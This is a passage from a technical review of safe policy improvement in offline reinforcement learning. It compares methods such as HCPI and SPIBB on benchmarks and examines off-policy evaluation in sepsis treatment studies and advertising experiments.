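For a gain of 0.02, this is about 15,500 trajectories if $\sigma = 1$ and about 1,400 if $\sigma = 0.3$. In the earlier example with two visits per patient, $\sigma$ is about 0.9 if the outcomes in the two months are independent, so a value of 1 is not extreme. A value of 0.3 is realistic only if returns vary little and the new policy stays close to the old one.

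The next table shows how often the clinic would adopt the better policy.

| Trajectories | $\sigma = 1$ | $\sigma = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7% | 16% |
| 1,000 | 16% | 68% |
| 4,000 | 35% | over 99% |
| 15,500 | 80% | over 99% |

With 1,000 trajectories and $\sigma = 1$, the clinic keeps the baseline 84% of the time and gives up 0.017 of the 0.02 gain on average. Detecting a gain of 0.04 takes about 3,900 trajectories, a quarter of the number needed for a gain of 0.02.

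An exact bound requires more data. With the truncated bound, a cap of 10 and $\sigma = 1$, detecting a gain of 0.02 takes about 40,000 trajectories, even if the cap does not lower the average. The clinic also needs data to find the policy. If it reserves a fifth of its records for this search, as HCPI does, the totals rise to about 19,300 trajectories with the t-test and 50,000 with the exact bound.

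### Other sources of the loss

The method in *SNPL* (2025) chooses and tests policies on the same data. It first makes a shortlist, adding random noise to each policy's lower bound and to the threshold of zero to limit how strongly the shortlist can depend on chance patterns in the data. It then corrects the lower bounds for the remaining dependence. It returns the policy with the highest estimated value among those whose corrected bounds are all above zero, or the baseline if there are none. Although this saves data, the noise can remove a good policy from the shortlist, and the correction lowers the bounds.

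Restricting the policies a method may return also reduces improvement, even when the safety test would pass. For a single decision, a policy that follows the new rule half the time and the baseline otherwise earns exactly half the new rule's gain. SPIBB's restriction can give up more. Suppose the best drug adds 0.2 to a patient's expected result compared with the standard drug, and doctors prescribe it to 10% of patients and the standard drug to the rest. Giving it to everyone would gain $0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.18$, but SPIBB gains nothing until the drug reaches the count threshold. With $N_\wedge = 20$, this takes about 200 patients in that state. If the threshold were the tens of millions of observations that the theorem requires, the drug would never reach it in practice.

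For methods that optimise a worst case, the improvement lost depends on the size of the ambiguity set. Lobo and colleagues tested credible regions and sets built from Hoeffding's inequality. The Hoeffding sets must work for every possible environment, not just those that are probable under a prior. The table shows the 5th percentile of each policy's return over posterior models.

| Method | RiverSwim | Inventory | Population, small sample |
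|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding sets | 51.5 | 0 | −8,648 |
| Credible regions, equal weights | 67.3 | 370 | −5,615 |
| Percentile at every step | 68.5 | 458 | −3,102 |

A return of 0 on the inventory problem is about what a shop would earn by buying no stock. Hoeffding sets with optimised weights did no better than that. The comparison favours the Bayesian methods because it uses the posterior to judge methods that do not rely on it, but a gap of 458 to 0 is too large for that alone to explain.

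### The gridworld and random-model benchmarks

The most direct comparison between the families is the benchmark by Laroche and colleagues. They generated a dataset, trained a policy with each method, calculated its true performance, and repeated this 100,000 times. In the 25-state gridworld, an agent tries to get from one corner to the opposite one. A move goes in the intended direction 75% of the time, to each side 10%, and backwards 5%. The baseline's performance is 0.4 and the best possible is 0.6, so the available gain is 0.2. Datasets ranged from 10 to 10,000 trajectories.

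Laroche and colleagues show the results in graphs and describe them without giving figures for each method.

| Method | Average of all runs | Average of the worst 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Plain optimisation in the estimated model | above the baseline, far from optimal | far below the baseline, at times even with large datasets |
| HCPI, $\delta = 0.9$ | cautious on small datasets, slightly better than plain optimisation on large ones | nearly safe |
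| Robust MDP, no safety test | worse than plain optimisation | too low to appear on the graph |
| Reward-adjusted MDP, no safety test | joint best | below the baseline on small datasets |
| Strict SPIBB | just behind the best | slightly below relaxed SPIBB |
| Relaxed SPIBB | joint best | above the baseline |

Plain optimisation did not improve steadily with more data. The baseline takes some actions so rarely that even a large dataset may contain only one or two examples of them, and the estimated model can badly overrate such actions. In this benchmark, plain optimisation gave actions with no data the lowest possible value, so the learner avoided them. More data could then make it worse, probably because a single lucky result could lead the learner to choose an action it had previously avoided.

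The other test used randomly generated environments with four actions and a single goal. (The main text gives 50 states, the appendix 25.) Laroche and colleagues constructed baselines whose performance ranged from a tenth to nine tenths of the way between the random policy's and the optimal policy's.

| Method | Weak baseline, average | Strong baseline, average | Strong baseline, worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
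| Plain optimisation | joint best | fourth, close behind | unsafe |
| Reward-adjusted MDP | joint best | second | unsafe |
| Strict SPIBB | too cautious on small datasets, then catches up | third | safe |
| Relaxed SPIBB | too cautious on small datasets, then catches up | first | safe |

With the strong baseline, HCPI and the robust MDP scored lower on average than these four, and neither was safe. Scores are scaled so that 0 is the baseline's performance and 1 is the optimum. The strong baseline is already close to optimal, so a score of −0.5 means losing only a twentieth of the distance between random and optimal performance. Laroche and colleagues still call that a good performance, and their theorem allows such a loss.

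With $\delta = 0.9$, HCPI offers hardly any guarantee. By the formula for the t-test, the "lower bound" is about 1.28 standard errors *above* the estimate, so a policy can pass even if its estimated performance is below the baseline's. Better estimators did not help much on the gridworld, where HCPI performed about equally with ordinary, per-decision and doubly robust estimates.

The robust and reward-adjusted MDPs failed their safety tests in every run. If the tests had been enforced, both methods would always have returned the baseline and lost the entire gain of 0.2. The tables therefore show how these methods perform without their guarantees. SPIBB's thresholds were also far too low for its theorem to give a useful guarantee, so the benchmark compares tuned algorithms and does not measure how much improvement would be lost under a binding guarantee.

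### Who ran the comparison, and what a fairer one would need

SPIBB's inventors ran this benchmark. They published their code and searched for good settings for the competing methods, but some of their choices affected the ranking. Their version of HCPI mixed a policy from an ordinary learning algorithm with the baseline in eleven proportions and returned the mixture with the highest bound on the held-out data. The original HCPI searches for a policy that it predicts will pass the safety test, then tests only that policy.

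The settings were also chosen by looking at true performance, which a clinic cannot do. This gives the most help to methods that are sensitive to their settings. The reward-adjusted MDP, for example, did well on the gridworld only within a very narrow range of penalties, so a clinic that had to guess the penalty would probably get a much worse result than the table shows.

A fairer comparison would give every method the same $\delta$ and $\zeta$ and choose the remaining settings in separate environments. It would use HCPI's original search and include the BCa bootstrap, which Laroche and colleagues left out because it takes too much computation. Some tasks should also have states that omit relevant information, which importance sampling can handle but SPIBB's model can't. Ideally, researchers who didn't invent any of the methods would run the comparison and report the mistake rate and the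 average gain as numbers.

The later benchmark by Nadjahi and colleagues isn't independent, because two of its three authors also worked on the first one. HCPI and the robust MDP again performed poorly. More recently, Engelen and colleagues and *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* evaluated new versions of SPIBB against ordinary SPIBB, so they don't show how SPIBB compares with a well-tuned HCPI.

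### When caution costs most and least

Cautious methods give up the most improvement when the baseline is weak. Most changes to a weak baseline are improvements, so even a policy based on a poor model is likely to beat it. With the weakest baseline in the random environments, plain optimisation did best both on average and in the worst 1% of runs. SPIBB's restrictions reduced improvement on small datasets without adding any safety.

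With the strong baseline, few changes are improvements, and a mistake can easily lose more than the remaining gain. Relaxed SPIBB did better than plain optimisation both on average and in the worst runs, so its caution improved performance. The gridworld result was similar despite the larger available gain, because the baseline's data covered the actions very unevenly. When Laroche and colleagues collected the gridworld data with a random policy instead, plain optimisation became safe with 100 trajectories. HCPI had more difficulty improving on the baseline with these data.

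Even with a strong baseline, cautious methods can give up some average performance. Nadjahi and colleagues used baselines designed to reach a distant goal, then added a second goal that was easier to reach. Plain optimisation and the reward-adjusted MDP had the best averages even with the strongest of these baselines, probably because the new goal offered a large and easy gain. But both were unsafe in the worst 1% of runs, while Soft SPIBB was safe in those runs and had a somewhat lower average overall. Soft SPIBB's average over the worst 0.1% of runs fell slightly below the baseline only when the baseline was strongest and there were fewer than 20 trajectories.

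Nadjahi and colleagues' Theorem 1 applies to soft SPIBB if the algorithm stops after one improvement step, and it needs no assumption about how quickly uncertainty grows. In the same experiments, stopping after one step made the algorithm no safer, and with large datasets it kept the policy from getting close to the optimum.

### Whether pessimism is optimal

Judging each option by a lower bound protects against lucky estimates, but this does not mean that pessimistic methods find the best policies. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, study the question for a single decision between $k$ options. Option $i$ has $n_i$ observations with average $\hat\mu_i$, and a rule chooses the option with the highest

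$$\hat\mu_i + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n_i}}$$

The rule is pessimistic when $\alpha$ is negative and optimistic when it is positive. When $\alpha = 0$, the rule is greedy and picks the option with the highest average. Regret here is the expected shortfall from the truly best option.

For suitable values of $\alpha$, all three rules have worst-case regret of order $1/\sqrt{n_{\min}}$, up to logarithmic factors, where $n_{\min}$ is the number of observations of the least-tried option. No rule can do substantially better. If a clinic has tried one drug only twice, a pessimistic rule will probably miss it when it is the best drug, and an optimistic rule may choose it when it is the worst. Worst-case regret therefore gives no reason to prefer pessimism.

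The rules differ in the data they need to do well:

| Rule | When its regret is small |
|---|---|
| Pessimistic | at least one good option has many observations |
| Optimistic | all options worse than some good one have many observations |
| Greedy | some good option and all worse ones have many observations |

The pessimistic rule's condition is usually the easiest to meet. Suppose a random $m$ of the $k$ options have many observations and the others have one each. The probability that the pessimistic rule has a lower regret bound than the optimistic one is at least

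$$1-\frac{m!\,(k-m)!}{k!}$$

This is only half for two options, but 99.6% for ten options of which five are well observed. In simulations that measured actual regret, pessimism was also the best rule in nearly all cases once there were many options. At a clinic, the well-observed drugs are the ones doctors prefer, so the case for pessimism is even stronger if the doctors choose well. If they have mostly prescribed bad drugs, a pessimistic rule stays with one of them, while an optimistic rule tries something better. This agrees with the benchmark's results for weak baselines.

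Xiao and colleagues also prove that no rule can be close to the best in every environment. With two options, biasing a rule towards option 1 lowers its regret where option 1 is better and raises it where option 2 is better. For any rule, there are environments in which the ratio of its regret to that of a suitably biased rule can grow without limit as data accumulate. They see this as challenging earlier claims, including those of Buckman and colleagues, that pessimism is optimal.

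A different criterion does favour pessimism. Suppose the true value $\mu_i$ of every option lies within $b_i$ of its estimate. Let $j$ be the option with the highest lower bound and $*$ the best option. Then

$$\mu_j \;\ge\; \hat\mu_j - b_j \;\ge\; \hat\mu_* - b_* \;\ge\; \mu_* - 2b_*$$

The pessimistic rule therefore forgoes at most $2b_*$. The loss is small if the best drug is well observed, but with only two observations of that drug the bound is too loose to be informative. Xiao and colleagues formalize this with a criterion that compares regret with the difficulty of estimating the best option's value. The pessimistic rule is nearly optimal by this criterion, but the greedy and optimistic rules are not. They present the result as a description of when pessimism helps, since another rule could do better under a different measure of difficulty.

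Similar results hold for sequences of decisions. *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) derives the same data requirement for a pessimistic algorithm as for plain optimisation in the estimated model. Pessimism's advantage is again that it is optimal under a weighted criterion.

These results measure the distance from the best option, whereas safe policy improvement is about the distance from the baseline. The same chain of inequalities shows that the pessimistic rule loses at most $2b_b$ relative to the baseline, where $b_b$ is the error limit for the baseline's value. In the earlier example with ten poor alternatives, the clinic had 1,000 records of the standard drug, so Hoeffding's inequality gives $b_b \approx 0.055$ with 95% confidence for all eleven drugs together. The pessimistic rule can therefore lower the success rate by at most 0.11, however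 little the clinic knows about the alternatives. The greedy rule lowered it by 0.3 in about six cases out of ten.

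## Use in medicine

Unlike the clinic in the examples, real hospitals rarely know their own treatment policy or record everything that matters about their patients. Researchers have studied the consequences mostly in the treatment of sepsis, a reaction to infection that can damage organs and kill. Doctors in intensive care must repeatedly decide how much intravenous fluid to give a patient with sepsis and how much of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. Experts still disagree about the best treatment.

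*Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (2026) describes the usual set-up. The records run from 24 hours before sepsis onset to 48 hours after, in four-hour steps, so each patient has at most 18 decisions. Five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor give 25 possible actions, and the outcome is whether the patient is alive after 90 days.

### An unknown policy and a substitute reward

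To compute importance weights, researchers have to estimate the doctors' policy from the records. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) sorts the measurements of 19,275 patients into 750 clusters and uses the clusters as states. With 25 actions, this gives 18,750 state-action pairs. The training data cover about 15,400 patients with an average of 13 decisions each, so there are around 11 observations per pair, and fewer for unusual treatments. Errors in the estimated probabilities multiply over a patient's stay. If each of 13 probabilities is 10% too low, the patient's weight is almost four times its correct value.

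The states are partly arbitrary. In another experiment, Gottesman and colleagues used 100 clusters and repeated the clustering from different random starting points. The resulting policies agreed with the original one on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 clusters, agreement fell to 14%. A bound that takes the states as given does not cover this source of error.

The reward is usually a substitute for what doctors care about. Survival is known only at the end, so Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, added rewards for intermediate improvements in the SOFA score, which measures organ failure, and in blood lactate, which rises when tissue lacks oxygen. The reward was 15 for survival and −15 for death. A change of $\Delta$ in lactate over four hours added $-2\tanh(\Delta)$, which keeps the reward for any one change between −2 and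 2.

If lactate falls by 1, the reward is about 1.5, as much as for a five-percentage-point increase in the chance of survival. Because the reward for a change in lactate is limited, a jump of 5 followed by a fall of 1 in each of the next five intervals gives a total reward of about 5.6, even though lactate ends where it started. Ignoring discounting, that is as much as for a 19-point increase in the chance of survival. A policy could therefore have a high $\rho$, with a valid lower bound, and still save fewer lives than the doctors do.

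Changing the reward also makes policies hard to compare. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) points out that off-policy evaluation estimates performance under one fixed reward, so it can't directly rank policies trained with different rewards.

### How a policy of never treating can look best

Gottesman and colleagues found that learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all of these patients receive aggressive treatment, and many die anyway. Because the data include so few untreated cases, the learning algorithm can rate minimal treatment above aggressive treatments with known bad results.

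Off-policy evaluation can repeat this mistake instead of catching it. When Gottesman and colleagues compared several policies using weighted per-decision importance sampling, the policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors appeared to be the best. Only patients who never received either treatment matched this policy, and they were less ill to begin with.

An invented example with a single decision shows the size of the effect. A hospital has 1,000 patients, and treatment helps both groups.

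| | 700 moderately ill | 300 severely ill |
|---|---|---|
| Share whom doctors treat | 50% | 99.9% |
| Deaths with treatment | 8% | 40% |
| Deaths without treatment | 10% | 60% |

Under the doctors' policy, 18.3% of all patients die. If nobody received treatment, 25% would die. Suppose the hospital records how ill each patient is and knows the doctors' exact probabilities of treatment. The 350 or so untreated moderate patients each have a weight of 2 under the never-treat policy, while an untreated severe patient would have a weight of 1,000. But there is a 74% chance that the records contain no untreated severe patient. In that case, weighted importance sampling averages over only the untreated moderate patients and estimates a death rate of 10% for the never-treat policy, below the doctors' 18.3%.

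A confidence interval computed by resampling the records can't account for a kind of patient missing from them. With 350 patients, the approximate 95% upper limit on the death rate is 12.6%, so a policy that raises the death rate by more than a third would pass the safety test.

Ordinary importance sampling avoids this error. If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, it divides the weighted number of survivors by all 1,000 patients and estimates a survival rate of 63% for the policy. The doctors' rate is about 82%, so the policy fails the test. The estimate is below the policy's true rate of 75% because the missing severe patients count as deaths, whereas weighted importance sampling leaves them out.

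Now suppose the hospital does not record severity. Doctors still see it and treat accordingly, but in the records every patient looks the same and has a 35% chance of going untreated. Every untreated patient gets a weight of about 2.9, and both estimators put survival at about 90%. Severity is now an unrecorded confounder, because it affects both treatment and outcome. More records make the estimate more precise without reducing this bias, and even an exact concentration inequality bounds the wrong number.

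### How few records carry the estimate

In the version of the example with recorded severity, there is about a one in four chance that at least one severe patient went untreated. Suppose there is exactly one. That patient has more weight than the 350 moderate patients combined. If the patient dies, the estimated death rate is 63%, and if the patient survives, it is 4%. The effective sample size shows the problem:

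$$\frac{(350\times2+1000)^2}{350\times2^2+1000^2} \approx 2.9$$

So 351 matching records are about as informative as three. Without the severe patient, the effective sample size is 350, but the estimate then leaves out the whole group that the policy would harm most. A small effective sample size is a reason to distrust an estimate, but a large one doesn't show that the data include the right patients. *Guidelines for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, a 2019 article in *Nature Medicine*, adds that the effective sample size depends on the policy under evaluation, so the size of a database alone is a poor guide to it.

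When Gottesman and colleagues evaluated a deterministic policy on real sepsis records, an average of only 25 of the 3,855 test patients (0.6%) had a weight above zero. These patients also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 intervals (about 15 hours) instead of 13 (52 hours). Even a policy that chose the doctors' most common action in each state matched only 167 patients.

Suppose the 25 patients were a fair sample with equal weights. If five of them died, the 95% confidence interval for the policy's death rate would run from 7% to 41%. The death rate in the whole cohort was 21%, so the data would show an improvement with 95% confidence only if at most one of the 25 died. But short stays select for particular patients, and a low-risk group could meet that standard even under a poor policy.

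Gottesman and colleagues recommend policies that stay close to the doctors' and give several treatments a positive probability, which raises the effective sample size. A doctor could then choose among a few recommended treatments. They also warn against reducing the number of actions too far. When their learner could decide only whether to put patients on a ventilator, it recommended ventilation noticeably more often than doctors did, because it had no other way to help a patient who needed more care. The excess disappeared when the learner could also recommend fluids and vasopressors.

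### What sepsis studies report

Raghu and colleagues used a doubly robust estimator to evaluate their policy, and their initial estimate was higher than the doctors' performance. Because the policy was deterministic, the importance weights often fell to zero and the estimate relied mainly on a model's predictions. They warned that the estimate might be unreliable, gave no lower bound, and wrote that they could not easily provide statistical guarantees.

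Gottesman and colleagues' experiment, in which survival earned 100 and death −100, shows how large an error a model can introduce. The doctors' policy was worth about 30, and the model estimated the learned policy's value at about 70. With discounting, even saving every patient would be worth only about 50 if stays kept their usual length. To reach 70, all patients would have to survive and leave after about seven intervals instead of 13.

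Raghu and colleagues also plotted deaths against the difference between the dose a patient received and the dose the policy recommended. For moderately ill patients, deaths were lowest where the two doses matched. Gottesman and colleagues found the same U-shaped pattern for a random policy and for one that never treats. Sicker patients receive higher doses and die more often, so a policy that recommends low doses will seem to match doctors' choices in the cases that go well. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* measures a similar association by regression. Adjusting for recorded differences between patients can reduce this bias but can't remove the effect of unrecorded ones.

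Several newer studies report confidence intervals. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) applied weighted importance sampling to 6,928 held-out patients and computed a confidence interval for the difference between its policy and the doctors' from 10,000 bootstrap samples. This method is close to HCPI's approximate safety test. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) used 500 resamples to compute 95% bootstrap intervals for differences from doctors. It kept all fitted models fixed, so the intervals omit the uncertainty from estimating them.

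The assumptions behind an interval can matter more than its width. *Learning from the Unseen* (2026) evaluated three simple policies on 500 stays, using a measure based on SOFA scores where lower is better. A standard method estimated the value of always giving fluids at 66.3 (95% interval 63.8 to 68.8), while a method that allows for hidden actions estimated it at 62.1 (interval 60.2 to 64.0). The 4.2-point difference between the two estimates is larger than the 3.8-point gap that the second method found between this policy and the next best.

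*EHR-MPC* (2026) used two methods to evaluate a policy based on a "digital twin", a model that simulates how a patient's condition will develop. The policy scored higher than the doctors' policy under weighted importance sampling, but the paper notes that this estimator has high variance. The other method ran the policy in the digital twin itself, so any error in the twin that made a treatment look good could also inflate the policy's score.

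*Position* (2024), which calls for reassessing reinforcement learning in treatment planning, reports more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on a public sepsis dataset. The results varied significantly with the evaluation method and with how states and rewards were defined. Random policies sometimes scored higher than learned ones. A single favourable estimate is therefore weak evidence that a policy would help patients.

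### Bounds that allow for unrecorded causes

Doctors base some decisions on facts that never enter the database. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues, 2021) describes a learned policy that consistently recommended vasopressors for patients near death. Doctors gave them only about 40% of the time, and much less in the last ten hours. The records did not show when families had decided, after talking to the doctors, to stop extraordinary measures, so Nanayakkara and colleagues caution that the difference does not mean the doctors were wrong.

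No statistical test can establish that the records contain every confounder. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2019), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, instead calculate how strong an unrecorded cause would have to be to change a conclusion. They limit its influence with a parameter $\Gamma \ge 1$. For any two actions $a$ and $a'$, recorded history $h$ and two values $u$ and $u'$ of the unrecorded cause,

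$$\frac{\pi_b(a|h,u)\,/\,\pi_b(a'|h,u)}{\pi_b(a|h,u')\,/\,\pi_b(a'|h,u')} \le \Gamma$$

With $\Gamma = 1$, the unrecorded cause has no effect on treatment. With $\Gamma = 2$, it can at most double the odds of one treatment over another, for example by raising the first treatment's probability from 41% to 59%. In the invented hospital, severe illness raises the odds of treatment by a factor of about 1,000, so if severity were left out of the records, $\Gamma$ would have to be far too large to be useful.

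If an unrecorded cause affects every decision, even $\Gamma = 2$ can make an estimate badly wrong. Namkoong and colleagues give an example in which treatment has no effect and an unrecorded trait fully determines the outcome. Suppose the half of patients with the trait survive and receive a drug with probability 59% at each decision, while the other half die and receive it with probability 41%. Among patients who receive the drug at five out of five decisions, 85% survive, and among those who receive it at 18 out of 18, 99.8% survive. Even with unlimited data, importance sampling treats these survival rates as effects of the drug.

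Namkoong and colleagues therefore assume that the unrecorded cause affects only one decision, at a known time. For sepsis, they choose the decision whether to give antibiotics on arrival, which an undiagnosed illness such as heart failure can influence. They assume that the team follows standard protocols afterwards.

A simple lower bound divides every positive weighted return by $\Gamma$ and multiplies every negative one by $\Gamma$. Suppose half the patients received antibiotics and 90% of those survived. If the return is 1 for survival and −1 for death, their average return is 0.8. With $\Gamma = 2$, the simple bound is $0.9/2 - 0.1\times2 = 0.25$.

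This is too pessimistic, because it lowers the weight of survivors without requiring the probabilities to add up to 1. It also adjusts the results of patients who received antibiotics, whose outcomes are known. Namkoong and colleagues adjust only the results of the other half, who did not receive them. In the worst case, those patients' odds of survival with antibiotics would be half as high, 4.5 to 1 instead of 9 to 1. Their average return would then be 0.64, which gives a bound of 0.72 for everyone.

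For patients with many different histories, the method finds this worst case by fitting a regression that predicts the return and penalises overestimates $\Gamma$ times as heavily as underestimates. Namkoong and colleagues prove that the estimate approaches the correct bound as data accumulate if the regression model has the right form. They do not give a failure probability for a finite dataset.

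The sepsis test used a simulator with 1,440 states, eight combinations of treatments and at most five decisions. The policies compared differed only in whether they gave antibiotics at the start, and in the simulator giving them was better. Namkoong and colleagues made the simulated doctors more likely to give antibiotics to patients who were going to do well anyway, which led standard evaluation to exaggerate the benefit.

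The autism test was based on a real randomised trial with children who spoke very little. One policy started with language therapy and added a speech-generating device after 12 weeks for children who responded slowly. The other used the device throughout. The unrecorded cause influenced who received the device at week 12. The outcome was the average number of utterances. The table shows the largest $\Gamma$ at which each bound still supports the better policy.

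| Simulation | True $\Gamma$ | Simple bound | Namkoong and colleagues' bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 5 | 1.75 | 5.6 |
| Autism, no confounding | 1 | 1.32 | 2.78 |
| Autism, with confounding | 2 | inconclusive | 4.2 |

In the sepsis simulation, the conclusion changes at $\Gamma = 5.6$, which corresponds to an unrecorded cause that moves the probability of antibiotics from 30% to 70%. The true value in the simulation is 5, but an analyst at a real hospital would not know the true value and would have to ask doctors whether an effect as large as 5.6 is plausible. In another version of the autism test, the policy that adds the device later was worse. Standard evaluation ranked it higher, but the new bound at $\Gamma = 2$ showed that confounding alone could explain its apparent advantage.

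The restriction to one confounded decision is the main obstacle for real sepsis data. A family's choice to end treatment comes late in a stay, not on arrival, and several such hidden influences may affect one patient's treatment. Namkoong and colleagues write that even two to five confounded decisions would need a new approach. They also found estimation difficult beyond ten steps because too few records matched the policy, and the usual sepsis set-up has up to 18 steps.

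### Departing from doctors only on strong evidence

Data that can't support a whole new policy may still support a few changes. Nanayakkara and colleagues score each treatment by combining its predicted value with the estimated probability that a doctor would choose it, and lower the score when the model is uncertain. They also use nine actions instead of 25, so that each has more data. The user chooses how much weight to give the doctors' behaviour. The score makes large departures from practice less likely, but it does not put an upper bound on the probability of harm.

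Expert-supervised reinforcement learning, which Sonabend-W and colleagues proposed in 2020, replaces such a score with a Bayesian hypothesis test. It draws many environment models from a posterior and, in each state, compares the learned action with the doctors' usual one. The new policy uses the learned action only if the posterior probability that it is no better is below a chosen level. For example, if the learned action is better in 930 of 1,000 draws, the policy adopts it at a level of 10% but not at 5%.

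The test applies to each state separately, so it does not bound the probability that the policy as a whole does harm. If the policy departs in 750 states, each time with just under a 5% probability of a mistake, about 37 of the departures would be mistakes on average. The posterior also assumes that the records contain all confounders.

The Seldonian framework lets users directly limit a particular kind of harm. *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas and colleagues, *Science*, 2019) applied it to simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. The algorithm adjusts the formula that determines a patient's insulin dose at meals, and a safety constraint guards against more frequent low blood sugar, which can be dangerous within hours. Diabetes also suits off-policy evaluation better than sepsis does because, as Gottesman and colleagues note, blood sugar can provide a reward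 at every step, whereas survival provides only one at the end.

Avery, da Silva and Jensen (2026), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies*, consider trials that give new treatments to one patient after another. Each patient should do no worse than under the standard of care, except for a tolerance $\omega$. But a patient who receives the new treatment never shows what the standard one would have done. The method uses old records to compute an upper limit $\hat U$ on that missing outcome, which holds with probability $1-\epsilon$, and requires

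$$Y - \hat U + \omega \ge 0$$

where $Y$ is the patient's outcome under the new treatment. The limit comes from conformal prediction. To allow for the cases in which $\hat U$ is too low, the method aims for a violation rate below the permitted rate $\alpha$:

$$\alpha' = \frac{\alpha-\epsilon}{1-\epsilon}$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the target is about 0.04. If the constraint contains four estimated outcomes instead of one, the target falls to about 0.01.

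Individual variation makes this requirement strict. Suppose the standard drug lowers blood pressure by 10 points on average, with normally distributed prediction errors that have a standard deviation of 8. The 99% upper limit is almost 29 points. A patient whose blood pressure falls by 15 on the new drug, well above the standard drug's average, still counts as a violation unless $\omega$ is nearly 14. Avery and colleagues acknowledge that the method may fall back on the standard of care too often.

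Tests of the method used a chemical-reaction simulator and MovieLens film ratings, not patients. In the film test, the standard policy recommended one of the five most popular films, and the method had to find less popular ones that users would rate nearly as highly. It kept violations below the permitted rate, and most of the violations it flagged were false alarms. Unconstrained optimisation far exceeded that rate. The guarantee requires correct weights when the old records come from a different policy or population. It also counts a slight harm and a fatal one equally, and Avery and colleagues warn that limiting the violation rate is not enough for most medical uses.

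### Expert checks before a trial

Li, Albert-Smet and Faisal (2020), in *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care*, asked three intensive care consultants to choose doses for ten recorded patients, as a step between retrospective evaluation and a prospective trial. Each consultant gave a preferred dose and a measure of uncertainty. Li and colleagues then checked how often a policy's dose was outside the range that any of the three would accept.

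| Share of doses that no consultant would accept | Fluids | Vasopressors |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors in the records | 13.3% | 3.3% |
| Earlier sepsis policy (Komorowski and colleagues, 2018) | 10.0% | 23.3% |
| Li and colleagues' policy | 3.3% | 3.3% |

The check revealed a problem with the earlier policy's vasopressor doses that a single performance estimate would not show. But Li and colleagues call it a small pilot study, and agreement with experts is not the same as better survival. The consultants also rejected 13% of the fluid doses that patients had actually received, perhaps because the treating doctors knew something that was not in the records.

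*Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) proposes a check that needs no panel of doctors. The check changes a patient's recorded measurements in a controlled way and compares the policy's response with treatment guidelines. For example, a policy that recommends a lower vasopressor dose when blood pressure drops sharply is flawed, whatever its estimated performance. The check can expose a dangerous policy before a trial, but it gives no lower bound on how well patients would do under a policy that passes.

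## Use in recommendation and advertising

Data from websites that recommend articles or choose advertisements avoid two of the worst problems of hospital data. Software makes the choices, so the site can log the exact probability of each one. The software also uses only information in its own database, so no unrecorded cause can influence both the choice and the outcome. A large site has hundreds of thousands of visitors a day. An episode is often a single decision, which keeps importance weights small. Thomas adds that companies commonly show random advertisements to a small share of visitors, so the log contains examples of every action.

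Other features make guarantees harder to obtain. At a click rate of 0.4%, 1,000 page views produce about four clicks. A search engine that chooses and orders five of 100 documents has about 9 billion possible rankings, and nearly all of them are missing from its log. Users' interests also change, sometimes within days.

### The Adobe experiments

Adobe sells software that picks the advertisement each visitor sees. Such software is usually designed to maximise the chance of a click on the current visit. Thomas and colleagues instead wanted to maximise a user's total clicks over many visits, which makes the problem sequential. They tested their truncated bound on a simulator that Adobe had trained on data from a Fortune 50 company's website. The simulator represents each user with 31 numbers, and the policy chooses between two classes of advertisement at each of 20 steps. When the policy chooses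 at random, about 0.38% of steps lead to a click.

The old policy averaged 0.0765 clicks per user, which is no better than random choice, and the new one averaged 0.086. With 2 million trajectories from the old policy, the 95% lower bound for the new one was 0.077, which certifies an improvement but might not justify the cost of switching. With 5 million trajectories, the bound was 0.0803, a guaranteed gain of 5% when the true gain was 12%. Hoeffding's inequality never gave a bound above −22.

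In his dissertation, Thomas repeated the experiment with data from a second company and needed far fewer trajectories.

| | First company | Second company |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers describing a user | 31 | 10 |
| Steps per user | 20 | 10 |
| Click rate, old policy | 0.38% | 0.432% |
| Click rate, new policy | 0.43% | 0.496% |
| Trajectories | 2 million | 100,000 |
| 95% lower bound on the new click rate | 0.385% | 0.447% |

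Halving the number of steps limits how large the importance weights can become, and Thomas also used per-decision weights. A tenth of his data came from a policy that chose actions at random.

Thomas and colleagues also ran Daedalus2, the repeated version of their improvement algorithm, on a second company's data. It collected batches of 50 to 500 trajectories, up to a total of 3,000, and improved the policy while never accepting a policy worse than the required level. They show the size of the gain only in a graph. The algorithm searches for a policy that is predicted to pass the test, which helps explain why so few trajectories were enough. But there were only ten runs, and ten runs without an error are compatible with an error rate of up to 26% per run. Thomas later used batches of 25,000, which he describes as a week of data from a small company, and again found clear improvements within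 100,000 trajectories.

No real visitor saw any of these policies. The simulator follows fixed rules, so it satisfies the assumption that the environment doesn't change, but a real website may violate that assumption. The simulator also gives every user the same number of visits. On a real site, an irritating advertisement could drive people away, so a policy with a higher click rate could get fewer clicks in total. In 2015, Thomas wrote that Adobe's researchers were using his bounds to evaluate new policies and working to transfer the technology to a product team.

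### Replacing a ranker when the bounds no longer overlap

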